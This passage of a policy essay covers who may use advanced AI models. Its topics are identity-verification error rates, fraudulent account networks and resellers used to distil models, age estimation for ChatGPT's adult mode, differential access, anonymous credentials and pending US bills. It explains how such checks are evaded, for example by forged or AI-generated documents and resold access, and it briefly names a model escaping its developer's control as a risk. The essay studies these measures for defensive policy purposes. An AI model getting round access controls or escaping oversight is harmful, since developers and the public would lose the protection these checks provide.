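Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself says that AI companies routinely distil their own models. The answer affects whether the copying was wrong, but not whether companies in China got past the country ban, since Anthropic did not sell to them at all.

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Checking accounts one at a time is a poor way to detect this kind of misuse, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many accounts. A leak rate also can't be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic can count the fraudulent accounts it found, but not those it missed or the attempts that failed.

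Some of this access came from resellers. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models. Resale defeats most user checks because the developer vets the account holder, but someone else sends the requests.

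Anthropic responded partly by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Honest students and founders presumably now face more checks, although they did nothing to cause the problem.

### A document and a selfie

OpenAI began asking some organisations for identity documents in April 2025. To unlock advanced models, a representative showed a government ID, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025).

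OpenAI's current rules are stricter. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after further attempts. The identity document must show a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait, and OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. For some features, it verifies the business instead of the person, or verifies both, and may compare the company's name, address and registration number with official records.

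Anthropic introduced similar checks in April 2026 through a company called Persona Identities. Persona collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

Software that checks an identity document against a selfie tries to establish that the document is genuine, that the face in the selfie matches the portrait, and that the selfie comes from a live person. If it succeeds, the developer knows the legal name of someone who was at the camera that day. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the rulebook of the US standards agency NIST, treats a person's suitability for a service as a separate question that identity proofing does not settle.

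The guidelines define three levels of assurance:

1. Level 1 gives some assurance that the applicant goes with a real identity. NIST designed it to limit attacks that fraudsters can repeat on a large scale, such as automated enrolment.
2. Level 2 requires more evidence and stricter checks of it, to stop basic forgery and the use of stolen documents.
3. Level 3 requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant at a controlled site and to record a biometric trait such as a fingerprint. It is meant to stop more advanced forgery.

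A check that someone completes at home with a phone can therefore reach level 2 at most. NIST allows software that judges documents to accept up to 10% of fakes and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Its limits for matching faces are much tighter, at one false match in 10,000 and one false rejection in 100.

### How often the checks fail

Between August 2023 and April 2024, the US government's General Services Administration recruited people from across the country to try five commercial remote identity verification products on their own phones. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, analysed the results for the 3,991 people who completed all five. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

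These rates may be too low, because people who gave up partway are missing from the results. They may also be too high for a service that allows retries. The participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to take a better photograph. Anthropic allows several attempts and says that a clearer photograph or a different document resolves most failures. If a second attempt failed independently of the first, the best product's 10.5% would fall to about 1%. The actual fall must be smaller, because a worn licence or a bad camera is likely to cause both attempts to fail.

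Error rates differed by race and skin tone. One product had an average rejection rate of 15.8%, but it rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants and of participants with darker skin, a larger difference than chance would explain. NIST says that a face-matching system may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for everyone together. If that limit applied to the whole identity check, the highest rejection rate allowed for any group would have been about 19.8%, and this product would have failed. Another product rejected Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders less often than average. The most accurate product showed no significant differences between groups, so the disparities are not inevitable.

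The study did not measure how many frauds each product caught, but the Department of Homeland Security did in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The department tested the three parts of the check separately and set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each.

| Question | Products tested | Result against the minimum standards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | 7 | Five accepted too many fakes; four rejected too many genuine documents |
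| Does the selfie match the portrait? | 16 | Ten met every standard |
| Is the person live? | 18 | Four stopped enough fake faces |

The document results were the worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes. In the simple model's terms, its pass rate was lower than its leak rate, so accepting documents at random would have worked better.

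Of the two best products, Microblink's accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's accepted more fakes (13.79%) but rejected fewer genuine documents (0.6%). The genuine documents came only from Maryland and California, so a service that accepts passports and licences from most of the world may do worse.

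Matching faces is easier, but systems are more likely to accept an impostor who is demographically similar to the document's owner. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high for such impostors, and only seven of the 16 systems handled them acceptably.

Products that check for a live person varied widely in effectiveness. Only one of the 12 that require no action from the user met the standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One product that does require action stopped every attack but rejected 6% of genuine users.

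Small error rates add up when an applicant has to pass every check. A service that combined Microblink's document check, that liveness check and one of the better face matchers would admit about 90% of honest applicants at the first attempt, assuming the three checks' errors were independent. The best complete product in the General Services Administration's study achieved a similar rate.

AI-made forgeries probably make identity checks less reliable. Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers increasingly use generative AI to produce convincing images and videos of documents and faces, and that every kind of remote check, even a video call with a trained agent, is somewhat vulnerable. Live capture and tests for a live person make such forgeries harder to use but can't stop them all. NIST therefore requires providers to look for signs of manipulation in everything an applicant submits. A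 leak rate measured with one set of fakes can quickly become outdated as forgery tools improve.

### Real people with real papers

The government tests measure how often software accepts a fake. They don't measure the leak rate, because many malicious applicants can use genuine documents, which the software is right to accept. A criminal may own a valid passport, and someone who wants to stay hidden may pay another person to verify an account.

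The next table shows how much this matters, using the error rates of the two best document checkers. It assumes that malicious people with real papers pass as often as honest users do. The share of malicious people who have real papers is illustrative.

| Malicious applicants with real papers | Leak rate, Microblink | Beats withholding if r is below | Leak rate, Incode | Beats withholding if r is below |
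|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 110 | 13.8% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.2 | 22.4% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 48.9% | 2.0 | 56.6% | 1.8 |
| All | 96.9% | 1 | 99.4% | 1 |

Microblink's low acceptance of fakes is a large advantage if no malicious applicants have real identity documents. But if half of them do, the two products are nearly equal, and neither justifies releasing a capability with a harm ratio of 3. Current products can match the 90% pass rate of the simple model's strong check, but they could match its 5% leak rate only if fewer than about one in 20 malicious applicants had real documents or could hire someone who did.

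This calculation leaves out deterrence. People who verify an account in their own name and then sell access to it may be easier to deter than the buyers, because the sellers take much of the risk for a small payment.

An identity check is much more useful against large-scale copying than against a single attacker. Under OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person, the campaigns that Anthropic described would have needed documents for about 24,000 people. Opening that many accounts with forged documents would take about 2.7 million attempts against Microblink's checker or 174,000 against Incode's, and a developer should notice either number. But a criminal who wants help with one break-in needs only one account. A document check is a first step against the harms that worry developers most in cybersecurity and biology, and any further protection has to come from vetting, filters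 or monitoring.

### Privacy and people without accepted documents

When TechRadar reported Anthropic's new identity checks in April 2026, some users were already worried about what would happen to their data. A store of passports and selfies is valuable to thieves, and people cannot replace a stolen face as they would a stolen password. Anthropic keeps the images off its own systems and limits what its supplier, Persona, may do with them. This reduces the number of copies, but a breach at one supplier could then expose the customers of several companies.

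Deleting the images quickly would help more. In the General Services Administration's study, the suppliers had to delete all participants' data within 24 hours. An AI developer could similarly keep only the name, the date and the result. It would then have less evidence for reviewing an appeal or investigating a forgery discovered months later, but keeping the name alone would preserve much of the deterrent.

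Identity checks also reduce anonymity, because even a perfectly secure one connects a legal name to an account. People ask AI models about their illnesses, their debts and crimes they have suffered, and some live under governments that punish dissent. A promise not to misuse identity data only partly addresses this, since Anthropic, like any company, must hand over data when the law requires it. The best approach is to ask for documents only where the danger justifies it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they verify users only for certain features or in certain cases, and people whom OpenAI does not approve keep the access they already had.

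People who cannot pass an identity check may have the most reason to object to it. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports, and refuses expired documents and temporary paper licences. In a post on its user forum, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asks whether a Russian passport rules someone out wherever they live. If it does, the check excludes people by nationality, including Russians who left the country years ago. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so many emigrants can probably still qualify, but recent arrivals may not have a permit yet.

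NIST suggests two remedies for people who lack standard identity documents. A trained "trusted referee" can decide difficult cases, such as a document that shows a former name, and an "applicant reference" can vouch for someone, such as a homeless person. NIST wrote these rules for government services, and AI companies need not follow them. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it will not give further details of a decision, though some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. Anthropic invites people who have used up their attempts to contact it and says it will take a look. Human review lets more honest people pass after the software rejects them, and it costs little if few people need it. Fraudsters may try to deceive the reviewer, so the reviewer needs training.

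### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan for an adult version of ChatGPT is a rare case in which a release waited on a user check whose error rate became public. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot. To keep children out without making most people show an identity document, OpenAI developed a model that estimates users' ages.

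In testing, ChatGPT's age estimator misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It also misclassified adults as minors, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to giving up more privacy to get out of the restricted teenage version.

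OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

A leak rate of 12% means that for every million minors using ChatGPT, about 120,000 could have opened the adult mode. Whether that justified withholding it from everyone depends on the harm ratio, r. If the estimator correctly recognised 90% of adults (an illustrative figure), releasing the adult mode behind it would have been better than withholding it as long as r was below 7.5. OpenAI may have thought the harm to children was great enough to put r above that threshold, or expected to bear most of the blame for that harm while gaining little from the feature.

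The estimator was not the only obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the final decision to pushback from all three groups. Some of them may have opposed the feature even with a perfect age check. The case is therefore good evidence that a weak check can delay a release, but not as good evidence that it can stop one permanently.

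OpenAI continued to sort users by age for another purpose. In August 2026, it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT without romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). If the age check misses 12% of minors, those teenagers keep the ordinary ChatGPT they already had, whereas the same mistake with the adult mode would have given them something new and more harmful. An error rate too high for releasing a capability can therefore be acceptable for adding a protection.

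## Proposals for finer control, and the case against them

More accurate identity checks would not show developers which applicants need a capability, or stop a government from banning a whole model overnight. Researchers, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed other remedies. Critics object that some of these would give a few organisations too much power and that others would make a dangerous release look safe.

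### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complains that developers usually decide on access by asking how criminals could misuse a capability. They seldom ask whether defenders could safely use it. IAPS calls its alternative differential access and describes three approaches:

- **Promote Access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer offers them widely, perhaps as open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt them.
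- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer vets users and gives different tiers different levels of help.
- **Deny by Default** suits the highest risks, such as a model that would let a small criminal group attack like a state. Only a few selected defenders get access.

To choose, a developer first scores the model's hacking skills on the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer scores several areas and uses the highest score, so a model with a 2 and a 5 counts as a 5. The developer then decides what it wants to protect and rates possible users on how securely they could handle the model and how much damage an attack on them would do. In the middle tier of IAPS's example, an independent researcher can get a demonstration exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target.

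Finer control would replace one decision about a whole model with many decisions about users and capabilities. Developers have already adopted much of it. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the 2025 report suggested forming a small coalition, with members such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, to repair widely used software. All three became Glasswing partners.

The weak point of the IAPS proposal is its score, which uses capability as a stand-in for risk because real-world risk is so hard to estimate. A more capable model also helps defenders more, so a high score does not imply a high harm ratio. IAPS partly allows for this by suggesting that a developer promote access even to a capable model if open models are already as good.

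In one of its four example schemes, "High-Capability Adversarial Testing as a Service", the model's operator, which might be a government, uses the model to attack organisations' systems at their request instead of giving them access to it. Only a handful of people can use the model. A power company, for example, would learn how the model had broken into its network but could not direct it at anyone else. The operator would still have to confirm that the company owned the network, and could serve only as many customers as it had the staff and computing power to test.

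IAPS concedes that managed access is complicated to run, may delay honest defenders, and could widen the gap between rich and poor organisations or even provoke lawsuits. It also says that strict denial creates an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain similar tools by theft or from open models while most defenders have never used them.

### A federal programme for defenders

Developers also choose which defenders get access without seeing classified intelligence about who is under threat. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, therefore propose a US government programme to run alongside the companies' schemes. The National Cyber Director's office and the National Security Council would lead a task force to set priorities. The White House would then negotiate agreements guaranteeing federal agencies, contractors and other important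 defenders access to current and future models.

The proposal fills a gap because Glasswing's members scan commercial and open-source code, but only the government can repair the software it wrote for itself. Under the memo, federal agencies would also test automated break-in tools on their own networks and later offer such tests to utilities and local governments.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give no total budget, but they say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. At that ratio, the money needed to scan 1,000 hospital networks with Mythos would cover about 25,000 with a cheaper model, if the cheaper model were good enough. They want the agreements to cover both kinds of model.

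A list of important defenders has the same drawback whether a company or a government writes it. Officials would gain bargaining power over the companies. These officials had already objected to Glasswing's expansion in April, partly because it might slow the government's own use of Mythos. The memo also gives the National Security Agency a leading role in the automated testing. The agency breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so it has reasons to want some flaws left open.

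Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access alone does little for a hospital without security staff. They point to an American programme, UPGRADE, which is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams builds a digital copy of a hospital's network so that engineers can test a patch without endangering patients. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest starting with firms that run security for many customers, because one improved product can protect all of them.

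CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from another Washington think tank, likewise says that trusted access helps only when combined with quick decisions about which flaws matter and a working process for repairing them. It asks Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* also proposes grants, training and places to test defensive tools. These measures raise the benefit b in the simple model, which can make a leaky check worthwhile when it wasn't before, but they don't help a developer tell users apart.

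### Credentials that several developers accept

A penetration tester who wants to use Claude, GPT and Gemini currently applies to three companies, which ask for overlapping evidence on different schedules. With a portable credential, a trusted body, such as a professional association, university or government agency, would vet the tester once, and all three companies would accept the result. In genetics, a standards body called the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health already publishes a "passport" format for sending one institution's statement about a researcher to other institutions' databases.

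Portability would shorten the wait and make careful vetting affordable. In the simple model's example, a developer that captured a fifth of the benefit would pay at most about $6.50 per applicant for the strong check. If four such developers had the same applicants and split the cost of a $20 check, each would pay $5.

Sharing one check among several services has a mixed effect on the leak rate. An attacker who has a 5% chance of passing each of four independent checks has a 19% chance of getting into at least one service. A single shared check keeps the chance at 5%, but an attacker who passes it gets into all four. Sharing is safer if any one of the models would be enough for the attack, and less safe if the attacker gains from having several.

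A tester wrongly refused by the vouching body would be shut out everywhere, whereas today a refusal by Anthropic does not bind OpenAI. Several competing bodies would reduce that risk but would let applicants look for the most lenient one. If the fees or paperwork resemble those of existing security accreditations, large firms will handle them more easily than independent researchers will.

### Anonymous credentials

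A portable credential with a name on it also leaves a record of which AI services someone uses. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, looked at tools that protect privacy while showing that an online account belongs to a real person. The cryptography behind such tools goes back to the 1980s, and it can prove a qualification as well as personhood. Suppose that a hospital's security analyst wants to prove that she is a vetted defender without giving her name:

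1. The analyst shows her passport and certificate to the issuer, say a professional association. The issuer learns who she is and what she is qualified to do.
2. The issuer signs a digital statement that its holder is a vetted defender until the end of 2027. The statement works only with a secret number that never leaves the analyst's phone.
3. When she opens an account with an AI developer, her phone produces a mathematical proof that she holds a valid statement and knows the secret number. It sends neither of them. It also derives a pseudonym from the secret number and the developer's name, so she always has the same pseudonym with that developer and a different one with every other.
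4. The developer, in the role of verifier, checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It learns that this issuer vetted somebody as a defender, and it learns the pseudonym. The issuer does not learn that she has opened the account.

If the issuer gives each person only one credential, the pseudonym also prevents anyone from opening thousands of accounts. That would help against the large-scale copying that Anthropic reported in February.

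Governments have begun to try the idea for simpler facts, such as age. In July 2025 the European Commission released a prototype app that lets people prove to a website that they are over 18 without giving their name or date of birth, and five EU countries agreed to pilot it. The app would suit a service like ChatGPT's shelved adult mode. A credential for vetted defenders is harder to issue, because a passport proves someone's age but not their profession.

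Anonymous credentials lose some of the benefits of identity checks. A developer can ban a pseudonym, but the same person can go to another developer under a new one, and the police cannot use the developer's records to trace an attacker. In the simple model, fear of being traced cut the weak check's leak rate from 30% to 15%, and an anonymous credential would lose most of that gain. The issuer could keep a way to unmask a holder after a serious crime, but users would then have to trust it not to unmask them for anything less. Anonymous credentials therefore seem better suited to keeping children out of adult services than to controlling who may use AI to write exploits.

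Privacy advocates might also worry about how a government would use such credentials. If most users had already held a credential showing only that they were US persons, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June without collecting passports. The order would also have been much easier to obey. A nationality ban that makes an American company cut off all its customers is hard to sustain for long, but one enforced silently on users' phones could last for years.

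### Monitoring records that stay with the customer

Some organisations would pass any vetting but cannot let an AI company keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company's 30-day retention rule caused them problems. A bank that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts, and some rules restrict who may read material such as privileged legal documents.

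Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September, the customer can hold the records under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of these records for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends any warning to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced a system with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining prompts or answers.

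The scheme works best against a thief with a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to catch both. It works badly when the customer itself is the problem, because a front company would receive the warnings about its own misuse. Anthropic therefore has to vet the organisation, and it limits the scheme to eligible customers. An attacker who spreads the work over several customers' accounts might also be harder to spot when each customer holds its own records.

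Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so it relied on filters and the customers' good reputations.

Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Such firms already have people who watch for insider threats. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to provide the staff to review alerts. For a small clinic or a five-person law firm, that may be as much of an obstacle as the retention rule was.

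### Notice periods and narrower orders

None of these tools would have helped much on 12 June, when Anthropic had a few hours to sort its users. A law could require two weeks' notice before the government restricts who may use a model that is already on sale. With that notice, Anthropic could have started checking its customers. This would burden the government little, but it would have left the model open to the people the order was meant to exclude and given them a reason to use it quickly before they lost access. Any such law would need an exception for emergencies, and officials regarded the situation in June as an emergency.

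It would help if an order required a developer to block a dangerous capability for everyone immediately, but allowed more time to apply any rule about who may use the rest of the model. In June, that would have meant blocking requests to find and exploit software flaws while lawyers and most programmers kept access to the model. A filter built overnight would have been crude and refused a lot of harmless coding work, but it would have affected fewer people than a complete shutdown.

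Another way to avoid sorting existing users is to debate a model's release before it has any users. CSIS supports the 30-day pre-release review that a presidential order called for on 2 June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later.

An order can also name organisations, as Lutnick's second letter did. Developers can apply such an order quickly because they know their business customers by name, but it lets officials favour some organisations over others.

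Anthropic has proposed restricting models according to the harm they could cause. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers might pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

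This would make a repeat of June much less likely, which is one reason to read it sceptically. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The simple model supports part of that complaint, because a fixed threshold suits a single disaster better than thousands of ordinary crimes. In the example, a hundred attackers who each do $1.5 million of damage cause $150 million in all, which is far below the threshold but more than the benefit to a million honest users.

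### Safe harbours for careful checking

A safe harbour like the one for shippers of Russian oil could protect developers that check their users with due care. These developers could then serve groups they now refuse out of caution.

The difficulty is defining due care. Suppose regulators approve both a $2 check that admits 30% of malicious applicants and a $20 check that admits 5%. A developer that has no liability after using either check will choose the cheaper one, whatever harm results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes a blanket safe harbour for severe harms, because without liability a developer would face no consequences for neglecting its other duties.

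A narrower version could meet that objection by waiving the fine for mistaking one user's nationality or employer but leaving the developer liable if a user it admitted caused a catastrophe. Regulators would also have to retest the approved checks regularly, because forgers would concentrate on whatever check the law accepted.

### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, three proposals would give the US government lasting powers over advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a revision of a bipartisan bill from July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and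 Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
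| Effect on sudden orders | Unclear | Moves the main decision to before release | Allows emergency halts almost immediately; most other measures wait 18 months |
| What an order acts on | The model | The model | The model, and limits on how it is developed |

Hashim and colleagues mention no notice period in any of the three, no duty to aim an order at particular users, and no safe harbour for developers that check users carefully. The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to the first two. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the Act would provide due process and a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. But "targeted" might mean aimed at one model rather than at particular users, and an emergency halt to a model with millions of users could resemble the June shutdown. The draft would also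 make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which moves away from a safe harbour.

MONITOR would do most to prevent a repeat of June, since a model still awaiting approval has no customers to cut off. But licensing can move only as fast as assessors can test models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the staff for it. It suggests that, with about five leading developers, government testing might be quicker than building a private industry of assessors. If approval were slow, only large companies could sustain the wait.

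The bills must also specify which models they cover. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July version set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in a model's training and based heavier duties on a company's spending. Both figures are easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so these criteria are coarse too.

Supporters of a stronger law object more to companies making these decisions at all than to coarse orders. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports asked for binding government standards. In their view, even a finely graded access programme is a set of rules that a company wrote for itself and can rewrite.

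### Whether finer control encourages risky release

A developer with a vetting programme may persuade itself that a limited release is safe even when a capability is too dangerous to give to anyone outside the laboratory, and it would earn revenue from the release. If the developer had no way to check users, it would probably recognise the danger and withhold the capability.

The simple model shows when this happens. In the example where attackers do $5 million of damage each, r is 5, so a developer with k = 0.3 acts as if the harm ratio were 1.5. Without a check, it withholds because 1.5 is above 1. With the weak check, it expects to keep 60% of the benefit and let through harm worth 45% of the full benefit (30% of 1.5), so it releases. Society loses $90 million that it would not have lost without the check.

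The weak check leads this developer to make that mistake at any r from about 3.3 to 6.7, and the strong check does so from 18 to 60. But the strong check leads it to behave better at every r from about 0.35 to 18, where it would otherwise have released to everyone or withheld something useful. A good check therefore does harm only with the most dangerous capabilities. The developer doesn't make the mistake if it bears its full share of the harm, which is another argument against a broad safe harbour.

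Overconfidence can have the same effect even without a gap in liability. If the strong check actually admitted 30% of attackers instead of 5%, a release at r = 5 would lose $60 million instead of gaining $65 million. Developers rarely know their leak rates, and the rates they do measure are based on known fakes. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to verify what a developer says about its model.

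Vetting users can also lead a company to build a more dangerous model than it would build for the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that such restricted models are valuable targets. The leak rate therefore has to include theft, which vetting applicants cannot prevent.

Withholding a capability does not always keep it unavailable for long, since another company may release an equally capable model within months. This is a persuasive reason to give defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, because they can use the head start to make repairs. It is a much weaker reason to give vetted laboratories help with designing a pandemic virus, because a few months' access would not make everyone else immune. IAPS's framework is least convincing for capabilities like this. It allows developers to deny a capability to everyone, but even at the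 highest risk it urges them to look for a defender who could benefit.
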